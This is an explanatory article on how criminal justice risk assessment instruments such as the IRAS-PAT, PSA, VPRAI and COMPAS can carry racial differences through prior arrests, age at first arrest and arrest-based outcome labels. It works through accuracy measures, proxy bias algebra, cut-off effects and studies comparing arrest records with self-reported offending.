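# Racial associations in criminal justice risk assessments: prior arrests, age at first arrest and the outcomes they predict

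## What do criminal justice risk assessments count, and what do they predict?

A criminal justice risk assessment instrument is a scoring rule that estimates the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest, from facts about a person. An official looks up or asks for a handful of facts, gives each one points and converts the total into a risk level. These facts are the instrument's predictors, and a common one is the number of prior convictions. The instrument's outcome label is the recorded event that its makers built or tested it to predict, such as an arrest within two years.

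Almost no instrument uses race to calculate its score. The argument about race concerns the predictors and the outcome labels, because both come largely from police and court records, which can differ between groups for reasons other than what people did. For the same reason, it helps to distinguish rearrest, reconviction and reoffending, which officials often use interchangeably. Rearrest is a new arrest, reconviction is a new conviction, and reoffending is a new offence, whether or not anyone noticed it.

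Judges, probation officers and prison staff use these scores at different stages. The Judicial Conference of Indiana's *Indiana Risk Assessment System* (2010) contains five instruments. One is for bail decisions. Another is a short screener that accompanies the report a judge reads before sentencing. People who score high on the screener get a longer assessment, which probation and parole officers use to plan supervision. Prison staff complete a fourth instrument at intake and a fifth in the months before release.

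Pretrial use is common but not universal. By 2019, 49 of California's 58 counties used an instrument alongside money bail, according to a Public Policy Institute of California report reprinted in the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017). Ohio left the choice to local courts, partly because concerns about bias ended support for a statewide requirement. Instruments can also be used for purposes they were not designed for. The federal courts built their Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to improve supervision, and the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018) notes that the office had not fully examined such tools for sentencing.

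### How points become a risk level

Indiana's pretrial instrument, the IRAS-PAT, is short enough to set out whole. It has seven items:

- Age at first arrest: 1 point for 32 or younger.
- Warrants for failure to appear (missing a required court date before trial) in the past 24 months: 1 point for one, 2 for two or more.
- Three or more past sentences to jail or prison: 1 point.
- Work at the time of arrest: 1 point for a part-time job, 2 for none.
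- Less than six months of stable residence at the current address: 1 point.
- Illegal drug use in the past six months: 1 point.
- A severe drug problem in the same period: 1 point.

The total runs from 0 to 9. A score of 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 moderate, and 6 or more high. The University of Cincinnati researchers who developed the instrument gave a failure rate for each level, counting a missed court date or a new arrest as failure. The rate was 5% for low, 18% for moderate and 30% for high. About seven in ten high-risk defendants therefore neither missed a court date nor were arrested again.

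Police arrested Sierra DeWees, an 18-year-old with no criminal or juvenile record, after a burglary in 2020 in which she allegedly drove the others to the house. Justice Goff (2022), writing for the Indiana Supreme Court in *Sierra M. DeWees v. State of Indiana*, recounts that county staff gave her one point for her age at first arrest, two for having no job and one for recent drug use. Her total of four put her at moderate risk. The age item adds a point for anyone first arrested before 33, so every defendant under 33 gets that point, whether or not they have a prior record.

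The two points for unemployment were harder to justify, because Indiana's scoring guide gives zero to anyone in full-time schooling and DeWees was a high-school senior. The state's Court of Appeals called those points unreasonable and treated her as low risk. The Indiana Supreme Court vacated that decision and upheld the trial judge, who had refused to ease her bail. The judge had cited both her score and her unemployment, although unemployment already made up half the score. The Supreme Court held that Indiana's judges must consider the assessment result but need not follow it. The *Indiana Pretrial Services Rules* (Indiana Courts, 2026), in force since 14 April 2026, still require judges to consider it.

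### Six instruments compared

Other instruments follow the same pattern but use different factors. Researchers at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) by searching about 750,000 past cases for the facts that best predicted what happened before trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the organisation that supports its users. Virginia has its own instrument, the VPRAI. COMPAS, a commercial product at the centre of a long dispute about race, has a broader scope than the pretrial tools. England and Wales use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS).

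| Instrument | Main use | What it counts | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | Pretrial release | Prior convictions, a past sentence to incarceration, missed court dates, pending and current charges, age at current arrest | Failure to appear; new arrest; new violent arrest |
| VPRAI | Pretrial release | Prior convictions, missed court dates, pending and current charges, current supervision, work, drug abuse | Failure to appear or new arrest, as one outcome |
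| IRAS-PAT | Pretrial release | Age at first arrest, past jail or prison sentences, missed court dates, work, housing, drug use | Failure to appear; new arrest |
| PCRA | Federal supervision | Prior arrests, record on supervision, age, work, drug and alcohol problems, social ties, attitudes | Recidivism, mainly as rearrest |
| COMPAS | Several stages | Criminal history, substance use, family, work and schooling, housing | Recidivism |
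| OGRS | Probation and sentencing | Prior convictions and cautions, age, sex, current offence | New conviction or caution |

None of the three pretrial tools counts prior arrests, though critics of these instruments often have that number in mind. The PSA and the VPRAI count convictions instead, and the only arrest history the IRAS-PAT uses is when the first arrest happened. The VPRAI has no age item. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the PSA uses age at current arrest in its new-arrest score but not in its failure-to-appear score. In the violence score, age matters only for people aged 20 or younger whose current charge is violent.

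Designers set the weights by how strongly each fact was associated with the outcome in past data. On Virginia's VPRAI, a current felony charge for drugs, theft or fraud adds 3 of the 14 possible points, more than any other item, while two or more violent convictions add 1, on top of the 2 for having any conviction. The points measure the chance of a missed court date or any new arrest, not the seriousness of the charge, which the judge considers separately.

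COMPAS is harder to inspect because its details are proprietary. When the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, listed the factors used in common instruments, it could give only broad categories for COMPAS.

Several of these instruments are also changing. APPR's current *PSA Scoring Manual* (March 2022) lets places that had already tested the instrument locally keep the 2020 rules, so two versions of the definitions can be in use at once. Virginia's officers work from version 4.5 of the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), but three local agencies had moved to the PSA by April 2024. The department expects the whole state to follow by the end of 2028, according to its *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025).

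### From offence to sentence

An offence usually counts towards a risk score only after other people have acted on it. Somebody reports it, or an officer comes across it. Police arrest a suspect, a prosecutor files a charge, a court convicts and a judge passes sentence. Some cases drop out at every step. Indiana's guide lists dismissal and diversion (a programme that replaces a conviction) as reasons a charge may go no further.

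Hardly any predictor comes from the start of this chain. Drug use in the IRAS-PAT is an exception, since a defendant can admit to it. Age at first arrest and the PCRA's prior arrests come from the arrest step. In Indiana, a first arrest counts even without a conviction, so a defendant arrested at 19 and never convicted gets the point. The PSA and the VPRAI both score pending charges, which come before any finding of guilt. Prior convictions come after one, and jail and prison terms come last. The IRAS-PAT counts time in jail awaiting trial only if a judge later credits it towards a sentence.

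The outcomes are mostly recorded at an earlier stage, arrest. The PSA therefore predicts arrests largely from convictions, so a case that is later dropped counts as a failure if the arrest happens during release, even though it would not count as criminal history. OGRS counts a new offence only if it leads to a conviction or a caution. Failure to appear is recorded separately, because it begins with a missed court date rather than an arrest, and a court usually records it by issuing a warrant.

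Risk assessments can define the same step differently. The PSA's outcome measure counts a citation or summons as an arrest even if the person isn't taken to jail, while the IRAS-PAT's first item counts an arrest only if the person was taken into custody. What counts as a conviction also changes with the law. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services tells its officers to disregard marijuana misdemeanours that will qualify for automatic expungement, so a person with no other convictions scores two points lower for the same conduct.

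Official descriptions of risk assessments tend not to distinguish arrest from reoffending. Indiana's policy describes the pretrial tool as a measure of the "risk to reoffend", but the tool's scoring guide gives rates of new arrest. Whether arrest is a good proxy for reoffending is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between groups.

### Measuring accuracy

In *Differences in the Predictive Accuracy of IRAS-PAT Assessments*, the fullest public test of the IRAS-PAT, Lowder, Lawson and colleagues (2022) followed 6,919 defendants in 12 Indiana counties from their release until their cases closed. They defined a new arrest as a new booking into jail on a new charge.

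| Risk level | Defendants | New arrest | No new arrest | Share with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,451 | 219 | 2,232 | 8.9% |
| Moderate | 3,245 | 665 | 2,580 | 20.5% |
| High | 1,223 | 378 | 845 | 30.9% |
| All | 6,919 | 1,262 | 5,657 | 18.2% |

The risk levels fall in the right order. A common measure of how well scores rank people is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it (a tie counts as half). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The IRAS-PAT's total score had an AUC of 0.66 for new arrests, which is "good" by the field's conventions. Still, if someone picked one of the 1,262 defendants with a new arrest and one of the 5,657 without, and guessed that the higher scorer was the one arrested, they would be wrong about a third of the time.

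The AUC measures how well an instrument ranks people by risk, not whether its predicted rates are accurate. The 2010 guide listed new-arrest rates of 0%, 7% and 17% for the three risk levels. In the later test, moderate-risk defendants had new arrests more often than the 17% listed for high-risk defendants. This is good evidence that a judge should not assume "moderate" means a fixed percentage, but only weak evidence that the instrument got worse, because the two samples may differ in how long researchers followed people and in what they counted.

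The false positive rate is the share of people who did not have the outcome but whom the instrument rated high risk. In the table, that is 845 of 5,657, or 15%. The rate depends heavily on the cut-off. If a court also treats moderate risk as grounds for concern, 3,425 of the same 5,657 people become false positives and the rate rises to 61%, although their scores are unchanged. Comparisons of false positive rates between groups therefore mean little unless one knows which cut-off the researchers chose.

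A risk assessment is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. A calibrated assessment can still have a score gap, which is a difference in average scores between groups. A score gap can arise because the groups behave differently, because police record one group's behaviour more fully, or because the assessment uses a predictor that has little to do with risk and is more common in one group. Any of these could produce the same gap, so a gap alone is not evidence of error.

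In the Indiana data, comparing the average scores of two groups did not show whether members with the same score had the same odds of a new arrest. Defendants under 33 averaged 3.69 points and older defendants 3.26. Yet when Lowder and colleagues compared people with the same score, adjusting for county and time at liberty, the odds of a new arrest were almost identical for the two age groups (odds ratio 1.01). Men and women had nearly the same average score (3.48 and 3.53), but at the same score, women's odds of a new arrest were about a fifth lower than men's. The instrument therefore overstated women's risk of a new arrest relative to men's.

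The report nonetheless found only limited evidence of bias by sex. It tested whether a given rise in score corresponds to a larger rise in risk for one group than for another, rather than whether the scores were calibrated for each group. An instrument can pass that test and still be miscalibrated, so the meaning of "no predictive bias" depends on which property the researchers examined.

All of these calculations use booking records to determine who reoffended. Some of the 5,657 defendants without a new arrest may have committed undetected offences, and some of the 1,262 who were rearrested may have done nothing wrong. Such errors would mostly make the comparison less precise if they were equally common in every group. But if they are more common in one group, an instrument can be perfectly calibrated to rearrest and still misstate that group's risk of reoffending.

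## How can a score that leaves out race still carry it?

A risk assessment that leaves out race gives the same score to any two people with the same answers, but those answers may not be equally common in every racial group. In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) left race out when they modelled rearrest from people's criminal histories at sentencing, and the predictions still differed by race.

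Critics call a predictor that carries information about race into a score a racial proxy. The term covers three situations, which differ in whether the score is wrong and about whom. In the first, members of one group have offended more. In the second, they have offended no more than anyone else but were more likely to be arrested each time they did. In the third, the predictor is more common in one group, for whatever reason, and can partly substitute for race in a model that leaves race out.

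### When one group offends more

Suppose police catch the same share of offences in every racial group, and one group commits more offences per person. Prior arrests then differ by race because offending does. If past offending predicts future offending equally well in each group, the resulting gap in scores reflects a real difference in the likelihood of reoffending. One can still object to detaining people on that basis, on grounds of fairness rather than accuracy.

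*Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023), a review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, finds that offending differs by race for some crimes and traces the difference largely to where people live. It describes race as a marker of accumulated adversity, not a direct cause of violence. Fewer than 5% of Black children grow up in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate below 10% and more than half of Black fathers present, compared with 63% of white children in comparable conditions. The review finds that neighbourhood, personal poverty and exposure to high-risk peers explain a substantial part of the Black-white gaps in offending and victimisation, and often all of the Hispanic-white gaps. Researchers cannot fully test this explanation for the Black-white gaps, because even the poorest urban areas where white people live are considerably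 better off than the average Black neighbourhood.

The size of the racial difference in offending also depends on the crime. Researchers trust homicide figures most, and in 2015 Black men were victims of homicide at 9.8 times the rate of white men. Since most violence occurs within racial groups, a gap that large is hard to explain by policing alone. For property crime the evidence is mixed, and for using, possessing or even selling drugs, studies often find no significant racial difference. Conduct therefore explains racial differences in records of serious violence far better than it explains differences in drug records. Risk assessment instruments do not necessarily weight these records accordingly. The most heavily weighted item in the VPRAI, for example, covers drug felonies along with theft and fraud.

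### When the same offence leads to arrest more often

Differential enforcement is a difference between groups in the chance that the same offence leads to arrest. Suppose everyone in two groups commits four offences, and each offence has a 10% chance of leading to arrest in the first group and a 20% chance in the second. The expected number of arrests on a person's record is then 0.4 in the first group (4 × 0.1) and 0.8 in the second (4 × 0.2).

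Many instruments score whether a person has any record, so the share with at least one arrest matters too. If arrests are independent, a person in the first group has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of never being arrested, which leaves 34% of the group with a record. In the second group, 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, have a record. The table adds a third group, whose members commit eight offences each and face the lower chance of arrest.

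| Offences per person | Chance of arrest per offence | Expected arrests | Any arrest | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 34% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 59% | 18% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 57% | 19% | 3.8% |

An instrument that gives a point for any prior arrest would give it to 25 more people in every hundred in the more heavily policed group, even though everyone in the first two rows behaved identically. That part of the score gap is entirely error if the score is read as a measure of offending.

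In the last two rows, doubling the chance of arrest and doubling the number of offences leave almost the same arrest records, so an analyst with only those records could not tell which had happened. The two causes can also combine. A group that offended 1.5 times as often and faced 1.5 times the chance of arrest would have 2.25 times the arrests.

Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, argue that bias in arrests may be a key source of bias in risk instruments, and that most research misses it by treating arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. Counting convictions instead does not automatically solve the problem, because convictions follow from arrests.

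Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate how much the choice between arrests and offences matters for real instruments. They took 10,000 people from arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated four scores for each, none of which uses race: the PSA's two arrest scores, the VPRAI and a version of OGRS. They matched people of different races on sex, broad age band and number of arrests for each type of crime. Black people scored higher than matched white people by 0.5 to 2.8% of each instrument's range. The Hispanic-white gaps were 0.3 to 1.2%.

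Next they estimated the offences that the arrest records had missed. They reversed the example above, dividing arrests by the chance of arrest per offence, so 0.8 arrests at a 20% chance imply four offences. They took arrest rates by race, age and sex from two national surveys, one in which people described their own drug use and drink-driving, and one in which victims described crimes against them. They then added the estimated offences to people's records and matched people again, this time on offending. The Black-white gap grew to between 4.5% and 11.0% of the range.

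The direction of that change follows almost automatically from the surveys. If they show a higher chance of arrest for Black people, then Black people will have more arrests on average than white people with the same offending, and that difference affects the scores. The sizes are less certain, because Zilka and colleagues applied national rates to one county and had to assume which individuals had committed the missing offences. Their result suggests that matching on arrests can hide most of a gap, but it doesn't reliably measure the gap's size. The result also depends on how much arrests per offence differ by race, which varies by crime.

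### When a predictor stands in for race

The last way race can enter the score is through how designers calculate the weights. Economists call this omitted-variable bias, and it can occur whatever the reason the predictor differs by race. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply this concept to pretrial instruments.

Let Y be the outcome, X a predictor such as having a criminal record, and R race, coded 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants. Suppose the full relationship is:

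Y = a + bX + cR + e

Here b is the difference in the outcome between people of the same race whose X differs by one unit, and c is the difference in the outcome between Black and white people with the same X. The constant a is the starting level, and e is everything else that affects the outcome, which is assumed to be unrelated to X and R.

The predictor and race are also related to each other, and a second regression describes how:

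R = g + dX + v

The slope d is the change in the share of Black defendants when X rises by one unit. It need not reflect any causal link. The constant is g, and v is the part of race that X cannot account for, which by construction is uncorrelated with X. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

Y = (a + cg) + (b + cd)X + (e + cv)

A designer who leaves out race is estimating this last equation, in which the coefficient on X is b + cd. The b term is what X predicts among people of the same race, and the cd term is what X predicts only because it is a clue to race. The cd term disappears if c is zero, meaning race adds nothing once X is known, or if d is zero, meaning X is equally common in both groups. With several predictors, the formula still holds for each one, except that d comes from regressing race on all of them together.

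Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with 100 imaginary defendants, half Black and half white, where the outcome is failure to appear. Forty of the 50 Black defendants and 15 of the 50 white defendants have a criminal record. With race in the model, the weight on a criminal record (b) is 0.541 and the weight on being Black (c) is 0.330. Black defendants make up 40 of the 55 people with a record (73%) and 10 of the 45 without one (22%), so the difference between those shares (d) is about 0.505. Without race in the model, the weight on a criminal record rises by cd, or 0.167, to 0.707, which is b + cd up to rounding.

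Their coefficients imply the following predicted chances of missing court:

| Defendant | Model with race | Model without race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 4% | 11% |
| White, record | 58% | 82% |
| Black, no record | 37% | 11% |
| Black, record | 91% | 82% |

The inflated weight widens the gap between the average scores of Black and white defendants. The gap would be 27 points if a record counted only for its within-race value of 54 points, but it is 35 points when a record counts for 71. Yet compared with the full model, the race-blind model understates the chance of missing court for Black defendants and overstates it for white defendants. Of the defendants in the table, the white defendant with a record is arguably treated worst, with a predicted risk 24 points higher than in the full model.

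Whether the extra weight is an error therefore depends on what c stands for. It could reflect unmeasured circumstances that make it harder to get to court, such as insecure work. The race-blind score would then be higher for everyone with a record, including people who don't share those circumstances. If the outcome were rearrest, c could instead come from police arresting one group more readily for the same conduct, and the extra weight would carry that difference in enforcement into the score. The algebra is the same in both cases. Yang and Dobbie treat all such proxy effects as unwarranted and propose a way to remove them while keeping the predictors.

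In real data the extra weight can be small. Yang and Dobbie also studied 264,379 Black and white men released before trial in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The predictors differed a great deal by race, with Black defendants averaging 1.89 earlier failures to appear and white defendants 0.86, but leaving race out barely changed the weights. Each earlier failure to appear added 2.4 percentage points to the predicted chance of another, with or without race in the model. Ten more years of age lowered the prediction by 2.6 points with race and 2.8 without. The largest change was for drink-driving charges, which lowered the prediction by 6.4 points with race and 7.2 without.

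The other predictors had little to absorb because c was only 3.5 points. The difference in earlier failures to appear accounts for a gap of about 2.5 points in predicted risk (1.03 more failures at 2.4 points each), while the change in that item's weight accounts for roughly a tenth of a point. These weights suggest that most of the racial gap in predictions comes from differences in people's records, although Yang and Dobbie describe the proxy effects of commonly used instruments as substantial. Proxy effects might be larger in a model of rearrest because the raw gap was wider there, with 30% of Black defendants and 19% of white defendants rearrested.

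The formula also suggests a test for proxies, which *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes. An auditor builds the model with and without the protected trait and compares how heavily each version relies on the suspect predictor. If the reliance falls when the trait is included, the predictor was partly a substitute for the trait. However, the test detects only the cd part. A predictor can pass even if police records inflate it for one group, because the inflation is already in X. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the predictor measures conduct equally well in both groups.

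### Why a high cut-off magnifies the difference

In the four-offence example, the more heavily policed group had twice as many expected arrests per person as the other group, but 3.5 times the share of people with two or more arrests and about seven times the share with three or more. Cut-offs on a risk score magnify group differences in a similar way. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) formalized this pattern as a theorem about false positives called the Surveillance Ceiling.

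The theorem uses a simplified instrument that checks yes-or-no risk markers, such as a prior conviction or a pending charge, and flags anyone who has at least a set share of them. It assumes two groups in which the same proportion of people will go on to commit a violent offence. Markers are equally common in both groups among these future violent offenders, but more common in the more heavily policed group among everyone else. The basic version also assumes that markers are independent of one another within each of these categories.

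Suppose non-offenders in the two groups have any given marker with probability 15% and 35%, and the instrument flags people with at least half the markers. The binomial formula then gives these false positive rates:

| Markers checked | Needed for a flag | Less policed group | More policed group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.0% | 25% | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.025% | 12% | about 490 |

Both groups' false positive rates fall as the instrument adds markers, but the less policed group's rate falls much faster. With more markers, the share each person has settles closer to the group average. A non-offender who averages 35% needs moderately bad luck to reach half, while one who averages 15% needs very bad luck. Pollanen's summary of the theorem describes false positive rates as growing rapidly with more markers, but the proof establishes that their ratio grows.

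The speed of that growth has a simple formula. For a cut-off share θ and a marker probability p, define

D(θ, p) = θ ln(θ/p) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − p))

This rate measures how quickly the chance of reaching the cut-off shrinks as markers are added. At a cut-off of one half, it is 0.337 per marker for the less policed group and 0.047 for the more policed group. Because the rates differ by 0.29, once there are many markers, every ten more multiply the ratio of the more policed group's chance to the less policed group's by about 18.

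If the cut-off is a fixed number of matches rather than a fixed share, false positives grow as more attributes are checked. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the example of a system that checks 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches three. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute in one neighbourhood and a 2% chance in another. The system wrongly flags 1.4% of innocent people in the first and 32.3% in the second, so a fourfold difference in the chance of a match produces a 23-fold difference in the rate of false alerts. With 200 attributes and the same cut-off, the same calculation gives higher rates, about 8% and 76%, but the ratio between them drops to between nine and ten. Real pretrial instruments have perhaps seven to ten items, often with different weights, so results for very long lists don't describe them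 closely under either kind of cut-off. But a high cut-off can still turn a moderate difference in records into a much larger difference in false positives.

Pollanen's main concern is precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In an illustration with ten somewhat correlated markers, 3% of each group will commit a violent offence, and the instrument flags 62.4% of those people. It also flags 1.1% of the others in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed group. Per 10,000 people in each group, there are 187 correct flags in both, but 107 false flags in the less policed group and 1,436 in the more policed group. Precision is therefore nearly six times as high in the less policed group (64%) as in the more policed group (11%), even though both have the same rate of violence.

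Pollanen checked the theorem against COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. Black defendants averaged 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, but their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high. This fits the theorem but doesn't show that surveillance in particular is the cause, because a group with longer records for any reason, including more offending, would show the same magnification.

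The same ambiguity affects the theorem. Its "non-offenders" are people who will not commit a *violent* offence but may have long histories of theft or drug dealing. More markers among them could come from heavier policing or from more non-violent crime, and the mathematics is the same either way.

The assumption about future violent offenders matters more. If police arrest one group more readily, its future violent offenders should also accumulate more markers, and the instrument should flag more of them. Pollanen tests a version where markers are 10% more common among violent offenders in the more policed group. The instrument then flags about 72% of them instead of 62%, and the precision gap narrows from roughly six-fold to five-fold. But this is a mild test, because markers are still more than twice as common among non-violent people in that group as in the other.

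In a harsher test, heavier policing doubles the rate of every marker for violent offenders and others alike, as in the four-offence example. Suppose each of ten markers appears in 30% of violent offenders and 15% of others in the less policed group, and in 60% and 30% in the more policed group. With a cut-off of five markers for everyone and violence still at 3%, precision is about 32% in the less policed group and 15% in the more policed one. The disadvantage remains, but the ceiling is gone. Raising the cut-off to eight for the more policed group alone would bring its precision to about 77%, while flagging 17% of its violent offenders, slightly more than the 15% flagged in the other group at a cut-off of five. Heavier policing has made the markers more informative in the more policed group. The harm comes from applying the other group's cut-off to it, and an instrument that leaves out race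 cannot apply a separate one.

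## Does the same number of prior arrests mean the same amount of past offending?

Police in the United States arrested adults about 7 million times in 2024. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) estimates that 2.1 million of those arrests were of Black adults and 4.6 million of white adults. Black people accounted for about 30% of adult arrests but about 14% of the population. Between 2020 and 2024, the arrest rate rose 12% for Black adults and fell 10% for white adults, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose by about a quarter. Among juveniles, the ratio rose by about a third.

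These figures are estimates because the federal government stopped publishing national arrest rates by race after 2020. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Methodology and Data Sources* (2025) explains that its researchers took each race's share of arrests in the agencies that reported a full year of data and applied it to the FBI's national totals. They also had to switch to different population figures after 2020, which could distort comparisons of rates before and after that year. But arrest counts, which don't depend on population figures, also fell less for Black adults (14%) than for white adults (29%) from 2019 to 2024.

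Racial gaps in arrest narrowed for a long time before the recent widening. According to the National Academies, they were largest in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the arrest rate for Black Americans fell by more than half in the two decades from the late 1990s. *Racial Disparity in Arrests Increased as Crime Rates Declined* (Redbird and Albrecht, 2020) found the opposite trend inside individual police agencies' areas between 1999 and 2015. The typical ratio of Black to white arrest rates, with more weight given to places with more Black residents, rose from 1.4 to 1.8 over that period. Both findings can be true, because the national gap also depends on where people live. If police in large cities cut arrests of everyone faster than police elsewhere did, the national gap could shrink while the gaps inside those cities grew.

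The gap is much smaller when measured by whether a person has ever been arrested. A 2014 study cited in *One in Five*, a report by the advocacy group The Sentencing Project, found that 49% of Black men and 38% of white men had been arrested by age 23. An instrument that scores only whether a person has any prior arrests would therefore pick up less of the racial difference than one that counts them.

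No comparable national series exists for Hispanic people. The FBI records Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so its white total includes many Hispanic people. Officials, rather than the arrested person, usually enter both race and ethnicity, and *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* documents how operational concerns limit later corrections to these records. Native Americans appear in the national figures, and their excess arrests are mostly for less serious offences. In 2019, police arrested them for drunkenness or disorderly conduct at a rate of 670 per 100,000, compared with 219 for Black people and 119 for white people.

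### Offending, reporting and arrest

A gap in arrests between groups can come from differences in offending or in enforcement. According to the National Academies, it can also arise if victims report one group's offences more often, or if police arrest more of its members for things they did not do.

Victims of violent crime can help to separate these causes because they often see the offender. In the national victim survey for 2012 to 2019, victims of serious non-fatal violence described 25% of offenders as Black, while 12% of the people surveyed were Black. They described 17% as Hispanic, almost the same as the Hispanic share of those surveyed. In a 2021 analysis cited by the National Academies, the criminologist Allen Beck compared such descriptions with police data. Black people made up 29% of the offenders whom victims described, about 35% of those in offences that reached the police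 and 36% of those arrested, so most of the difference between the first and last figures arises when somebody decides whether to call the police.

In police records of violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrest rates were either similar for Black and white offenders or higher for white offenders, depending on the offence.

Researchers can't make the same comparison for drug offences, which have no victim to interview, or for most thefts and burglaries, where the victim never sees the offender. For these offences, they have to ask people about their own conduct.

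Arrest records leave out much offending. Police cleared 47% of reported violent crimes and 17% of reported property crimes in 2025, mostly by arresting someone, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The number of arrests per reported offence also changes over time. Reported violent crime fell 9% in 2025 and property crime 12%, but arrests fell only about 2% and 5% in the agencies that supplied figures for both years. Arrests per reported offence therefore rose by roughly 8 or 9%.

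Incomplete records can understate Black people's past offending as well as overstate it. The National Academies' review notes that police solve a smaller share of serious crimes when the victim is Black. Since most violence occurs within racial groups, arrests may understate how much serious violence some Black offenders have committed. The review also finds signs of heavy policing for minor matters, including many stops that end in only a warning. A count that combines robbery and possession arrests could therefore understate robbery and overstate possession in the same neighbourhood.

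### How many offences lie behind an arrest

*Racial Bias in Criminal Records* (Grunwald, 2024) treats an arrest record as a measurement of past conduct, where error is the difference between the record and what the person did. It defines racial bias as error that makes the same record correspond to different amounts of offending in different groups.

The comparison can be written as a ratio:

R(k) = average offences of Black people with k arrests ÷ average offences of white people with k arrests

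A ratio of 1 means that k arrests indicate the same amount of past offending in both groups. A ratio below 1 means that the count overstates Black people's past offending relative to white people's.

Estimating such ratios requires data on both arrests and offending for the same people. The Pathways to Desistance study, which provides both, followed 1,354 young people with serious offences from adolescence into early adulthood and repeatedly asked them what crimes they had committed. Grunwald compared their answers with official arrest records for 2000 to 2010 from the study's two sites, Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix.

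| Type of offence | Black subjects, compared with white subjects with the same number of arrests | Black subjects' offences for every 100 by those white subjects | Hispanic subjects, same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 53% fewer offences | 47 | No reduction reported |
| Violent | 30% fewer | 70 | No reduction reported |
| Drug | 23% fewer | 77 | 19% fewer |
| Drink-driving | 56% fewer | 44 | 46% fewer |

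If a white person with three arrests for property crime had committed 30 thefts, the estimate implies that a Black person with three such arrests had committed about 14. An instrument that gives points for three arrests would score them identically. Anyone who used the white person's ratio of thefts to arrests to read that score as a measure of past stealing would think the Black person had stolen about twice as much as they had.

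The pattern across offences only partly fits what police discretion would lead us to expect. The estimated gap for drug offences is the smallest in the table, even though officers have wide choice in whom to stop for drugs. Property crime has one of the largest gaps, although police usually respond to a complaint. Drink-driving fits the expected pattern better, since officers mostly find it by stopping cars.

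Two groups with the same number of arrests can differ in average past offending even if police are equally likely to arrest members of either group for a given offence. These ratios therefore don't establish that police were twice as likely to arrest a Black subject for a given theft. That would follow if offences always rose in proportion to arrests, but they need not. Suppose every offence carries a 10% chance of arrest in both of two groups. In the first group, half the people have committed four offences and half have committed twelve. In the second, three quarters have committed four and a quarter have committed twelve. People with exactly one arrest will have committed 8.5 offences on average in the first group and 6.4 in the second, which is 25% fewer.

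This happens because a single arrest is weak evidence of how much someone has offended, so the best estimate still depends on what is typical of the group. Grunwald's ratios suit a judge or an instrument that must estimate past offending from the arrest record alone. They are weaker evidence about why the same record can reflect different amounts of offending. To isolate differential enforcement, a researcher has to compare how often people who have offended equally are arrested.

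In 2012, Crutchfield and colleagues compared police contact with self-reported conduct among American eighth graders, who are mostly 13 or 14. According to the National Academies, Black pupils were nearly twice as likely as white pupils to have had contact with the police, and differences in the conduct they reported explained only part of the gap. Raphael and Rozo found in 2019 that police were also more likely to formally book Black young people after an arrest than others facing the same charges, who more often got an informal outcome such as counselling and a call to their parents. The same incident can therefore leave one teenager with a fuller official record than another.

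### Can self-reported crime be trusted?

These comparisons depend on people reporting their crimes truthfully, or at least on different groups misreporting them to a similar degree. If Black subjects in the Pathways study concealed a larger share of their offences than white subjects did, they would appear to have committed fewer offences per arrest even if the same number of arrests reflected the same amount of offending in both groups.

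The difference in candour would have to be large to explain the whole result. Suppose white subjects admitted 80% of their offences, and people with the same number of arrests had offended equally. Black subjects must then have admitted only 38% of their property offences, 56% of their violent offences, 62% of their drug offences and 35% of their drink-driving. The gap for drugs is plausible. The gaps for property crime and drink-driving seem less plausible, because Black subjects would have to have hidden more than 60% of their offences from the same interviewers. Smaller differences in candour could still explain part of each estimate.

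Grunwald developed a new theory-based test for differences in how racial and ethnic groups report offending, and applied it to the Pathways data. The test found relatively little evidence of differences that would inflate the estimates, except possibly for drug trafficking. The drug estimate, already the smallest for Black subjects, is therefore also the most open to doubt. The test does not prove that no such differences exist, but the objection would also require a large gap in honesty between groups, so it is hard to attribute the property and drink-driving results entirely to differences in reporting.

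Subjects' reports of being arrested agreed moderately well with official records over seven years, and about equally well across racial and ethnic groups. This gives some support to their reports of offending, but people may be readier to admit an arrest, which an interviewer could look up, than a burglary that nobody connected to them.

People's own counts of their offenses would be noisy even if everyone tried to be accurate. Someone who sold drugs most weeks for a year has to guess at a total, and a few very large guesses can shift a group's average considerably.

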